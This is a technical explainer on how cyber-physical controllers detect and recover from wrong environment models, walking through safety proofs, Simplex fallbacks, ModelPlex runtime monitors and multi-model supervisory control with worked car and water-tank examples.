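# Recovering a cyber-physical system when its model of the environment is wrong

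## What it means for a controller's model to be wrong

A cyber-physical system is a computer controller together with the physical process it senses and acts on. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, robot arms, train controls and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. According to the *cyber physical systems* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the behaviour of such a system depends on both its computational and its physical parts. Engineers call the physical process the plant. For a car, the plant is the body, the brakes, the tyres and the tyres' grip on the road.

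In each cycle of the control loop, sensors measure the plant and its surroundings, software estimates the current state and picks an action, and actuators carry it out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, stress that each action changes both the environment and the observations used for the next decision. To choose an action, the controller has to predict its effects. The assumptions behind these predictions make up the controller's environment model. They cover how the plant moves, how strong disturbances such as wind or wheel slip can get, and what other agents nearby will do. When one of these assumptions is false, the controller keeps choosing actions, but for conditions that differ from the actual ones. Recovery means detecting the false assumption during operation and responding before it causes harm.

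### The condition inside a safety proof

Designers begin with a safe set, the states that the system must never leave. For a car with a stopped obstacle ahead, the safe set might be all states in which the gap to the obstacle is greater than zero. A safety proof shows that the controller keeps the system there. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such a claim as

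P → [α]Q

which reads: if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α. P describes the permitted starting states and Q the safe set. The program α contains the controller's decisions and also the differential equations of the physical motion. In plain words, if the start is safe and the world behaves as modelled, the system stays in the safe set. The condition on the start stands in the open, to the left of the arrow. The condition on the world is easier to miss, because it sits inside α.

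Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, bring that condition out into the formula. A model m, with its design-time data x, satisfies an abstract guarantee Ĝ. A real system w in real conditions e satisfies an operational guarantee G. The step from one to the other needs an assumption A that ties them together:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

where u stands for the whole combination of w, e, m and x. A theorem prover can settle the first term. It cannot settle the second, which is a claim about roads, tyres and pedestrians. If A is false, the theorem remains true and simply stops bearing on the car. Learned models do not escape this: *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise treats safety conclusions as conditional on assumptions about dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions.

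If a model is wrong, a safety proof about it gives no reason to believe that the real system is safe, though the system may still be safe, depending on the direction of the error. Platzer gives the example of an engineer who proves a model of a bouncing ball safe and then renames the file "car". The proof still goes through, but it makes no car safer. Platzer's proof about the ball also uses a false model. To keep the algebra short, it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and it concludes that the ball never rises above the height from which it fell. Real balls lose speed at every bounce, so the model fails a check against measurements, but the conclusion is still true of them.

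Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Assumptions about modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels they assigned, and assumptions about sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarest, partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction with cyber-physical systems.

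### A car that needs 25 metres, or 50

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. In its environment model, full braking slows the car at B = 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the predicted stopping distance is v²/(2B), or 400/16 = 25 m.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine-checked safety proof based on stopping distance. The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, under a given controller and model. For stationary obstacles, the invariant is that the gap exceeds v²/2B, the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v with braking power B. This establishes safety because the starting state lies inside the invariant, every state inside it is safe, and no round of the control loop leads out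 of it.

While the car brakes, the gap to the obstacle shrinks at the car's speed, v. If the brakes deliver B, the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so the margin between the two stays constant. A car that starts braking 30 m from the obstacle with a stopping distance of 25 m therefore stops with 5 m to spare.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It needs 50 m to stop, but the proof still certifies a 30 m gap as safe because the controller still calculates with 8 m/s². As the car brakes, its calculated stopping distance shrinks by only v/2 metres per second, while the gap shrinks by v. After 10 m of braking, about half a second, the 5 m margin is gone and the car has left the invariant. It hits the obstacle at roughly 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but its guarantee is conditional. Mitsch and colleagues state that collisions can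 never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model".

A controller that decides only at intervals needs more room still. Mitsch and colleagues add a term for the time ε between decisions, during which the robot may accelerate at up to A:

(A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With a decision every 0.1 s and A = 2 m/s², this comes to about 2.5 m. The car may then accelerate whenever the gap exceeds 27.5 m, so the verified controller still allows it to speed up at 30 m on the wet road.

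### Three kinds of error

The wet road is an example of wrong physics, meaning that an equation or a number in the model does not match the plant. Such an error can be hard to identify from outside. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the robotaxi company Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water on 20 April 2026 that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The filing does not give a cause, so the fault may have been in an estimate of the water or the car's grip, or in a rule about when to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo barred its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This keeps cars where the model's assumption is likely to hold, but does not help a car that is already in the water.

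A model can also be wrong because it underestimates a disturbance, even if its equations have the right form. Designers seldom assume that a plant obeys commands exactly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, let the physical effect of a command differ from the command by up to a fixed amount Δ, with wheel slip as their example, and require safety for every value in that range. If the car's braking may fall short of 8 m/s² by up to 1 m/s², the worst case is braking at 7 m/s², which stops the car in 28.6 m, within the 30 m gap. A shortfall of 2 m/s² increases the stopping distance to 33.3 m, which exceeds the gap. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) excludes abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance bounds from the guarantee.

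The line between these two errors depends partly on the designer's choice of Δ. Setting Δ to 4 would make the wet road an ordinary disturbance, but the car would then have to keep 50 m clear in dry weather too. This excess caution is the main reason why pessimism alone does not solve the problem. A wider range is also not guaranteed to contain the truth. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that models with uncertainty built in may still fail to capture the true environment.

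The remaining kind of error is a wrong model of another agent. A robot that predicts where a pedestrian will walk often has to estimate her destination. If its model does not include her actual destination, the forecast can be wrong even when the equations of motion are perfect. The error will also be in the same direction step after step, unlike random noise, which tends to average out.

A wrong model of the environment contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted motion. It classified each object it detected, usually assigned it a goal such as following its lane, and generated possible paths from the goal and the object's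 tracking history. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It also assigned none to objects in the class "other", which it treated as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier tracking history.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, so it was roughly 110 m away and could have stopped in about 29 m at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s². Over the next three seconds, the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane, and until 1.5 seconds before impact none of its predictions put her in the car's path. According to the NTSB final report, the system determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left.

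The system had reported no sensor failures, and investigators found no defect in the brakes. The model of the other agent was inadequate, although the physics was adequate. The model was not the only problem, since perception errors kept resetting the prediction. The human operator was also looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB faulted the company's safety culture.

A designer can avoid guessing a moving obstacle's goals by assuming only that it has a known top speed V, as Mitsch and colleagues do. The required gap then grows by V·v/B, the distance that the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes, plus a smaller allowance for reaction time. For the car at 20 m/s and a pedestrian who walks at no more than 1.5 m/s, the braking part is 3.75 m. This approach gives the weaker guarantee that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. The assumed top speed can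 also be wrong, for example if the pedestrian breaks into a run.

### Alarms, fallbacks and the missing undo

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether observations or actions fit the model. Some checks are very simple, such as whether an altimeter reports a negative altitude or whether a barometer delivers the expected 9 to 11 readings a second (Schwenger, 2020, *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*). Checks on a model of motion often use the residual, the difference between the model's prediction and the sensor reading. In the first tenth of a second of full braking, the car's model predicts that its speed will fall from 20 to 19.2 m/s. On the wet road the speed falls only to 19.6 m/s, leaving a residual of 0.4 m/s. Because sensors are noisy, designers must decide how much disagreement should trigger an alarm. Kurečka and colleagues describe the aim as catching a likely mismatch while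 keeping the probability of a false alarm bounded.

An alarm helps only if the system can respond usefully. One option is a fallback controller, which is simple, verified in advance, and takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. In Schwenger's account, its task may be a graceful shutdown. The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe. If the car's fallback is full braking, that region at 20 m/s on the wet road consists of gaps larger than 50 m, so an alarm at 30 m comes too late, however quickly the monitor raised it.

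A database can cancel a half-finished transaction and restore the earlier state, and many other programs can stop with an error message and do no further damage. Mitsch and Platzer explain that physical systems can't recover this way because "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". Suspending a moving car's software doesn't stop the car or restore the road it has already used up. A monitor that checks only for the forbidden event, such as coming within a foot of another vehicle, may therefore raise an alarm when a crash is already unavoidable. Mitsch and Platzer use ModelPlex, a method for turning a safety proof into runtime checks, to derive monitors that test a stricter condition, such as keeping a full stopping distance, which fails earlier.

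If a monitor in a car catches a bad command before it reaches the brakes or steering, the system can discard the command and substitute a safe one. The system can't intercept a skid this way, because the sensors can detect it only after it has begun. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise states that learned recovery is useful only while the system remains controllable and that it cannot repair a collision.

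Recovery is possible because a model's errors can be detected before the system becomes unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about systems with learned components, where confidence in the assumptions behind a safety argument may fall before any explicit violation occurs.

Researchers have developed four ways to use that interval. The system can fall back to a simple controller that its designers verified in advance. It can start with several candidate models and discard each one that an observation rules out. It can keep a single model but act more cautiously as the prediction errors grow. Or it can replace the assumptions that failed and derive a new controller from the revised set. These approaches differ on four questions: whether the system can detect the error in time, whether any available model is right, whether a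 safe fallback exists, and whether the switch itself does harm.

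## Handing control to a verified fallback

Engineers who rely on a fallback verify one simple controller in advance, together with a rule for switching to it. They do not try to verify the main controller or to repair the model while the system is moving. The main controller can be a large neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, because the safety proof does not depend on how it works.

The main argument for this approach is that a simple fallback takes less work to verify than a sophisticated controller. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes formal verification of sophisticated controllers as typically intractable. A controller that only brakes, or only drains a tank, has a few lines of logic, so a designer can prove properties that hold from every state it may have to start in. Engineers can also change the rest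 of the system, for example by retraining the neural network, without changing the fallback or its proof.

Switching is also fast because the software does not have to work out what went wrong first. If a car slows less than its model predicts, full braking is a sensible response whether the cause is water, worn tyres or a weak brake.

### The Simplex architecture

Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and their colleagues developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, it was originally meant to let engineers upgrade a control system safely while it was running. A new controller might contain a mistake, so a trusted one stood by to take over.

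A Simplex system pairs the fallback with an advanced controller, which pursues performance and may be unverified. In every control cycle, a piece of switching logic selects which of them acts. It relies on the fallback's recoverable region, S_r, which has to meet two conditions:

S_r ∩ S_bad = ∅ and reach∞(S_r) ⊆ S_r

The region contains no unsafe states and is an invariant of the fallback, meaning that if the system starts there, it stays there as long as the fallback is in control.

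The switching logic calculates every state the system could be in at the end of the cycle if it took the advanced controller's proposed action. The action goes ahead only if all of those states lie in the recoverable region; otherwise, the fallback acts instead. Since the system starts inside the region and neither an approved action nor the fallback takes it outside, it stays safe whatever action the advanced controller proposes.

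The car is approaching a stopped obstacle at 20 m/s on a dry road. Its fallback is full braking at 8 m/s², so a state is recoverable if the gap exceeds v²/16 metres, where v is the car's speed in m/s. The switching logic runs every 0.1 s, and the gap is now 27.2 m. If the advanced controller commands a steady speed, the car will be 25.2 m from the obstacle at the next check and will need 25 m to stop, so the switching logic allows the command. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap at the next check will be 25.19 m and the stopping distance 25.5 m. The switching logic therefore rejects the command, and the fallback brakes at once, stopping the car 2.2 m from the obstacle.

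### Enlarging the recoverable region

Many papers on Simplex assume that somebody has supplied a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Maderbacher and colleagues object that this leaves out the hard part. No algorithm can calculate the exact set of reachable states for every system that mixes software with continuous motion, so tools calculate a larger set that certainly contains it. This overestimate is safe, but it often makes the recoverable region much too small, so the fallback interrupts the advanced controller unnecessarily.

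Their remedy is to start with a small verified region and enlarge it during operation wherever the advanced controller tries to take the system. They illustrate this with a plant with a single variable x, which must stay between −3 and 8. The initial analysis proves the fallback safe for x between −1 and 2. At x = 2, the advanced controller proposes an "up" command that would take x to 4. The tool verifies that the fallback could keep x within its limits from there, and extends the region to 4.

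At x = 6 the same check fails because the fallback would let x keep rising past 8, the limit of the safe set. The tool then searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. It finds "down, down", adds this patch to the fallback and extends the region to 6. One more repair extends the region to 8.

The team also tested the method on a simulated race car, using simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback steers towards the centre line and stops, while the advanced controller follows a set of waypoints around the track. The first lap required many extensions, but later laps settled at around 40 each. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, an extension less than a second, and an ordinary switching check about 10 milliseconds. If the onboard computer is too slow to finish an extension in time, the fallback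 can take over temporarily and the system can use the finished proof later.

Each extension covers a neighbourhood around the new state. When the team made the neighbourhood four times as wide, the number of extensions over 7.5 laps fell from 2,945 to 803, but fallback takeovers rose from 123 to 268. This is because proofs about larger neighbourhoods fail more often. Repairing the fallback was far slower than extending its region. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the team recommends doing repairs in a simulator before deployment.

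The tool uses the plant model to calculate the recoverable region, and the switching logic uses it to predict the next state. Simplex in this form protects against a bad controller but assumes the model is correct, even when it simplifies the plant. The race-car model, for instance, treats the car as a point that can change its speed instantly.

On the wet road, where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², this assumption leads to a collision. The switching logic still calculates with 8 m/s², so it lets the car hold its speed when the obstacle is 27.2 m away. At the next check, with 25.2 m left, it hands control to the fallback as designed. The car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

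### ModelPlex and the water tank

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) extend the runtime check to the model itself with ModelPlex, a method they first presented in 2014. They point out that earlier Simplex methods assumed the system complies perfectly with its model. ModelPlex works out which conditions the sensor readings must meet for a safety proof to apply to the current run. If the readings fail those conditions, the fallback takes over.

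Their running example is a water tank. A controller sets the net flow f into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m, and at most ε seconds pass between two decisions. They write the model as a program in differential dynamic logic, the notation behind the formula P → [α]Q:

(f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0})*

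The statement f := ∗ gives the flow an arbitrary value, and the test after the question mark discards every run in which the condition is false, so the controller can pick any flow in the permitted range. Next, t := 0 restarts a clock. The part in braces describes the physics, in which the level changes at rate f and the clock runs at rate 1, as long as the level is not negative and no more than ε seconds have passed. The star at the end repeats the whole cycle any number of times.

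The safety claim is that if the level starts between 0 and m, it stays there after every run. The upper limit on f makes this provable, because a flow of at most (m − x)/ε, running for at most ε seconds, adds at most m − x to the level and so cannot lift it above m. Because the model permits a range of flows, the proof covers every controller that stays within the range, including one that always fills at half the permitted rate.

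To obtain a runtime monitor, Mitsch and Platzer turn the question round. They take two successive measurements and test whether the model can explain the step between them. Let x be the level at the previous sample, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the level, flow and elapsed time at the current one. With α standing for one cycle of the program, the model can explain the step if

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

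Unlike the square brackets in the safety claim, which cover every run, angle brackets claim only that at least one run ends as described.

A computer cannot evaluate this formula quickly, since it contains a loop, arbitrary choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover removes these before deployment. It replaces the loop with a single cycle, which is enough because the monitor runs again in every cycle. It solves the differential equation, which gives a level of x + ft after t seconds, and it substitutes the measured flow and time for the arbitrary choices. Only arithmetic remains:

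−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The prover cannot establish these conditions in advance, because they concern one run of the real tank. The monitor checks them by substituting the measured values into them.

Suppose the maximum level is 10, decisions come every 2 seconds and the level is now 9. The permitted flows run from −1 to 0.5, and the controller chooses 0.4. The model predicts a level of 9.8 two seconds later. The table compares a reading that matches this prediction with one that does not.

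| Condition | Sensor reads 9.8 | Sensor reads 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε | −1 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.5: true | −1 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.5: true |
| x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ | 9.8 = 9.8: true | 9.9 = 9.8: false |
| x ≥ 0 and x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 | true | true |
| 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε | 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2: true | 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2: true |
| Result | complies | violates the model |

A level of 9.9 is still safe, so a monitor that tested only the safety condition would raise no alarm. Suppose the reading was high because a faulty valve adds 0.05 to every flow. In the next cycle, the controller's rule permits a flow of up to (10 − 9.9)/2 = 0.05, and the controller chooses that maximum. The tank receives 0.1 instead, and two seconds later the level is 10.1. The safety monitor raises its first alarm only after the tank has overflowed. The ModelPlex monitor raises one at 9.9, and if the fallback then drains the tank at a commanded flow of −1, the level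 falls to 8 within two seconds.

Monitoring the invariant does not help here, because the tank's invariant is the same as its safety condition. Other systems have a stricter invariant, such as the car's stopping distance, but an alarm triggered when the system leaves the invariant is still too late, because the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the system safe. The invariant also describes only what the model preserves, so a state inside it is no evidence that the real plant follows the model.

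### What the three monitors guarantee

The check on successive measurements is the model monitor, which runs at the start of each control cycle. ModelPlex adds a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valves. For the tank, it mainly tests whether the commanded flow is within the permitted range. At level 9, a command of 0.6 fails this test and the system substitutes a safe command, so the tank never receives the flow that would have raised its level to 10.2. The controller monitor is the part of ModelPlex closest to classic Simplex.

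The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, and by then the tank may have overflowed. A prediction monitor tests in advance whether the proposed command would keep the plant inside the invariant until the next cycle, even if the plant deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount δ. With δ = 0.05, a command of 0.5 at level 9 passes the controller monitor but fails the prediction monitor, because the level could reach 9 + 0.55 × 2 = 10.1. A command of 0.4 passes both, since the level cannot exceed 9.9.

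Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem about each monitor:

- **Model monitor:** if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive samples passes, the current state is safe. The theorem says nothing about the next cycle.
- **Controller monitor:** if the current state lies in the invariant and the command passes, the state after the command still lies in the invariant, and the modelled plant can continue from there.
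- **Prediction monitor:** if the current state lies in the invariant and the command passes, every state that the plant can reach in the next ε seconds, with any deviation up to δ, also lies in the invariant.

Combining the prediction monitor with the model monitor protects the system against a wrong model. The prediction monitor keeps the system safe during the cycle in which the plant first departs from the model, and the model monitor detects the departure at the end of that cycle.

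The guarantee holds only while the deviation stays within δ. According to Mitsch and Platzer, every method needs such a bound, because a plant that may deviate without limit between two samples can become unsafe whatever the controller does. If the designer can't state a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at the sampling points, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to keep the system safe. The fallback's proof also relies on a plant model, so it can't cover arbitrary deviations either. On the wet road, the brakes deliver 4 m/s² less deceleration than the model predicts. A designer who had allowed for a shortfall of 1 m/s² would get an alarm there, but no guarantee that braking still works.

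The exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is too strict for real sensors, so Mitsch and Platzer also build tank models that allow for a known range of sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance.

They tested two of the monitors in a simulation of a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller issued an unsafe command, and the controller monitor caught it before it took effect. From 12 seconds on, a disturbance added 0.05 to the flow. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, when the disturbance had added a tenth of the tank's height to the level, and the fallback still kept the level within its limits. A controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance because it does not compare the plant with the model.

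ModelPlex monitors can be small enough to run in every control cycle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X generated controller monitors for a cruise control, a speed-limit controller and a ground robot, taking under 25 seconds for each. These monitors had between 78 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations. The evidence for the other types of monitor was more limited. Model monitors for the two car systems, generated with an older tool, had 1,111 and 19,850 operations, and Mitsch and Platzer produced a prediction monitor only for a water tank, partly by hand.

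### A neural network on the highway

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied ModelPlex to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. In their model, two cars share a single lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within fixed limits. The controlled car makes a decision at least every T seconds, and its brakes may vary in strength but always deliver at least b. When it is the car behind, it has to satisfy

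x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

where x_e and v_e are its position and speed, x_o and v_o are those of the car ahead, L is the length of a car and B is the strongest braking of the car ahead. If both cars braked now, the follower would stop more than a car's length behind the leader's position. With both cars at 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the follower needs 50 m to stop and the leader 25 m, so their positions must be more than 25 m plus L apart. Before it permits any action other than braking, the controller also allows for the distance that the car will cover before its next decision. If a proposed action fails the test, the fallback brakes.

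A proof in KeYmaera X shows that this model never leads to a collision, however long the trip. Prebet and colleagues then derived a controller monitor from the proof and used it in two ways. In a monitored network, the fallback's action replaces any unsafe action the network chooses. A shielded network keeps more freedom because the shield only removes the unsafe options from brake, idle and accelerate, and the car takes the remaining option that the network ranks highest.

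In the slides for their June 2025 conference talk, Prebet and colleagues give results for 1,000 simulated drives in each setting. They measured performance with the simulator's reward score, where higher is better.

| Behaviour of the car ahead | Measure | Network alone | Monitored | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | Reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Simulator's default | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
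| Emergency braking | Reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency braking | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5% and the shield didn't reduce it at all. When the car ahead braked hard, a crash was nearly certain without a safeguard, but either safeguard prevented every crash. All these drives started from states in which the fallback could still prevent a collision.

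Prebet and colleagues checked whether the network was safe without help, as the default drives alone would have suggested. They ran a verification tool that searches for every input on which a network violates the monitor's condition. In 3.6 hours it found 14,917 regions of such inputs. Starting the simulator from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have avoided.

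The team then trained a smaller network in traffic where the car ahead often braked hard. The network drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, but the tool found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs, and the simulator confirmed thousands of crashes. This is a strong argument for a verified fallback, because better training and a clean test record had not made the network safe, and the monitor did not depend on the network's safety.

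In 181 of the crashes in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking car ahead, the controlled car had performed an emergency brake, which should have kept it safe according to the proof. The cause was the simulator, highway-env, which approximates continuous motion in discrete time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared.

The simulator also differed from the written specification the team had based its model on. In the default configuration, a "brake" command lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responds to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. The other cars follow a model designed to study congestion and rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn about emergencies, although the specification allows them.

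The shielding method normally includes a model monitor, which checks that the surroundings behave as modelled, and constrains the network only while they do. In early experiments, the simulator diverged from the model so much that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed it and tested only whether the current state lay inside the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speeds because the simulator occasionally produced values outside the specified range. The zero crash figures in the table are therefore good evidence that a monitor and a fallback can contain a bad controller, but weak evidence that they can detect a bad model.

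### Fallbacks in recent designs

A verified fallback cannot help if the neural network's failure also disables the computer that runs the fallback. Neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, with large software libraries that attackers can exploit and graphics processors whose response times vary. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the neural network and the fallback in separate virtual machines on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both operating systems, isolates the two machines from each other. The fallback's machine also handles sensing, actuation and monitoring, so it can also take over when the neural network answers late.

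Nesti and colleagues applied this design to an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component in both. The pendulum's switching rule uses a set of states, calculated from the pendulum's equations, from which the fallback is certain to restore balance. The rover's rule relies less on a plant model. It sets limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles, which they suggest for systems whose unsafe situations are hard to describe with equations. The monitor returns control to the neural network once it is safe, but they warn that alternating between two controllers can itself cause instability.

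Recent work also tries to reduce unnecessary interventions. Perception Simplex, an earlier design, uses a simple detector based on lidar, a laser distance sensor, to look for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. The detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee can be used to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the system can respond only with a full stop, and it treats every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane.

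In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), the verified layer and the neural network exchange information. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the verified layer sends back the constraint that the action violates and requests another. It checks the new proposal and brakes only if that also fails. The guarantee still holds because no proposal takes effect without passing the check.

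Information also flows from the network to the verified layer. This is more contentious because safety standards forbid a verified layer to rely on unverifiable output. Bansal and colleagues let the verified layer use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works correctly and neither depends on obstacle detection nor feeds into it. They prohibit the verified layer from using any function that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault in that function could disable both the detector and the check on it.

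The drawback of the new design is a higher risk than under Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. If a fault passes along each link with probability 0.5, it reaches the driving command after this double failure with probability 0.75 without a verified layer, 0.5 under Perception Simplex and 0.625 under the new design. Bansal and colleagues say that neither design's guarantee covers this case. But it may not be rare, because both functions use the same camera and lidar data, and heavy rain or glare could degrade both at once.

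Both designs also assume that obstacles stand still. The guarantee extends to obstacles that move away from the car, which covers much highway driving, but not to those that cross its path, as the pedestrian in Tempe did.

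## Keeping several models and discarding those that observation refutes

A verified fallback protects a system by suspending its task, for example by stopping the car or draining the tank, until the main controller can resume. A system that holds several candidate models of its environment can often continue its task, discarding each model that an observation rules out. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s² when the designers had hoped for 8, a car that also has a controller verified for 6 m/s² can keep driving with a longer gap to the car ahead.

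Keeping several models also protects the fallback. If the car on the wet road had included a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² among its candidates, it would have started to brake about 50 m from the obstacle and stopped in time.

### One estimator per candidate

Stephen Morse of Yale University and other control engineers developed an early form of this idea, supervisory control, in the 1990s. Simpler schemes tried a list of controllers in a fixed order until one worked. In *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, Morse (1995) expects such a search to perform poorly on a long list and describes supervisors that use measurements to choose the next controller to try.

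For each candidate p, engineers design a matching controller in advance. While the plant runs, an estimator predicts its output as if p were true. The estimation error e_p is the difference between this prediction and the measured output. The supervisor condenses the history of these errors into a monitoring signal. Apart from a small constant and a term for the starting value, Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, define it as

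μ_p(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2λ(t − τ)) e_p(τ)² dτ

Each model's signal is a sum of its squared errors in which older errors count for less. From time to time, the supervisor switches to the controller for the model with the smallest signal. It limits how often it switches because rapid switching can destabilise the plant.

The constant λ sets how quickly past errors lose weight in each candidate's signal. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then reaches a wet patch where it can brake at only 6 m/s². During the first second, the 6 m/s² candidate is wrong by 2 m/s², and with λ = 0.5 per second its signal climbs to about 2.5. On the wet patch, this signal decays while the signal for the 8 m/s² candidate climbs from zero. After about half a second, the 6 m/s² candidate has the smaller signal. With λ = 0, this would take a full second, and longer if the car had braked for longer on the dry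 road.

An estimator can sometimes score many candidates at once. If each candidate predicts that a measurement y equals b times a known quantity x, with its own value of b, its squared errors add up to Σy² − 2bΣxy + b²Σx². The three running totals Σy², Σxy and Σx² are therefore enough to score every possible value of b. Morse uses a matrix version of this method for linear plants, which allows the candidates to form a continuum. Shahab and Miller (2021) point out in *Asymptotic Tracking and Linear-like Behavior Using Multi-Model Adaptive Control* that the method still becomes more complex as the uncertainty about the plant grows.

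Hespanha and colleagues prove that if one candidate matches the plant exactly and there is no noise, switching stops after a finite time and the output then converges to its target exponentially fast. With bounded noise and disturbances, switching may never stop, but all signals stay bounded. The designer does not need to know the noise bounds.

This guarantee is too weak for a car near an obstacle, because a bounded position can still be on the far side of the obstacle. The supervisor also acts on its best guess from the start. While the car cruises, candidate braking decelerations of 8, 6 and 4 m/s² all predict its motion equally well, so the supervisor may pick 8 and allow a gap of 25 m. On a wet road, the mistake would become apparent only when the car first braked hard, too late to avoid a crash.

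### Speculating where the model fails

Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. Justified speculative control, which Nathan Fulton and André Platzer presented in 2018, combines such a learner with the ModelPlex monitors. As long as the model monitor detects no deviation from the plant model, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. The safety proof therefore covers everything the learner does during this time, including its mistakes in training.

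When the model monitor reports a mismatch, the learner may speculate, which means trying actions outside the verified set. This is allowed because the proof no longer applies, so an action in the verified set may cause a crash. Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives the example of an obstacle that the model leaves out. The learner also receives a reward based on a numerical version of the model monitor, which measures how far the observed motion is from the modelled motion. For the water tank, a level of 9.9 where the model predicts 9.8 would be a smaller departure than a level of 10.1. The reward encourages the learner to return to conditions that the model describes.

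Speculation lets the system keep acting when it has no correct model, but without a safety guarantee. Fulton and Platzer (2019) aim to provide one in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, model update learning, prepares several verified models before deployment and eliminates the wrong ones during operation.

### Changing the model, controller and proof together

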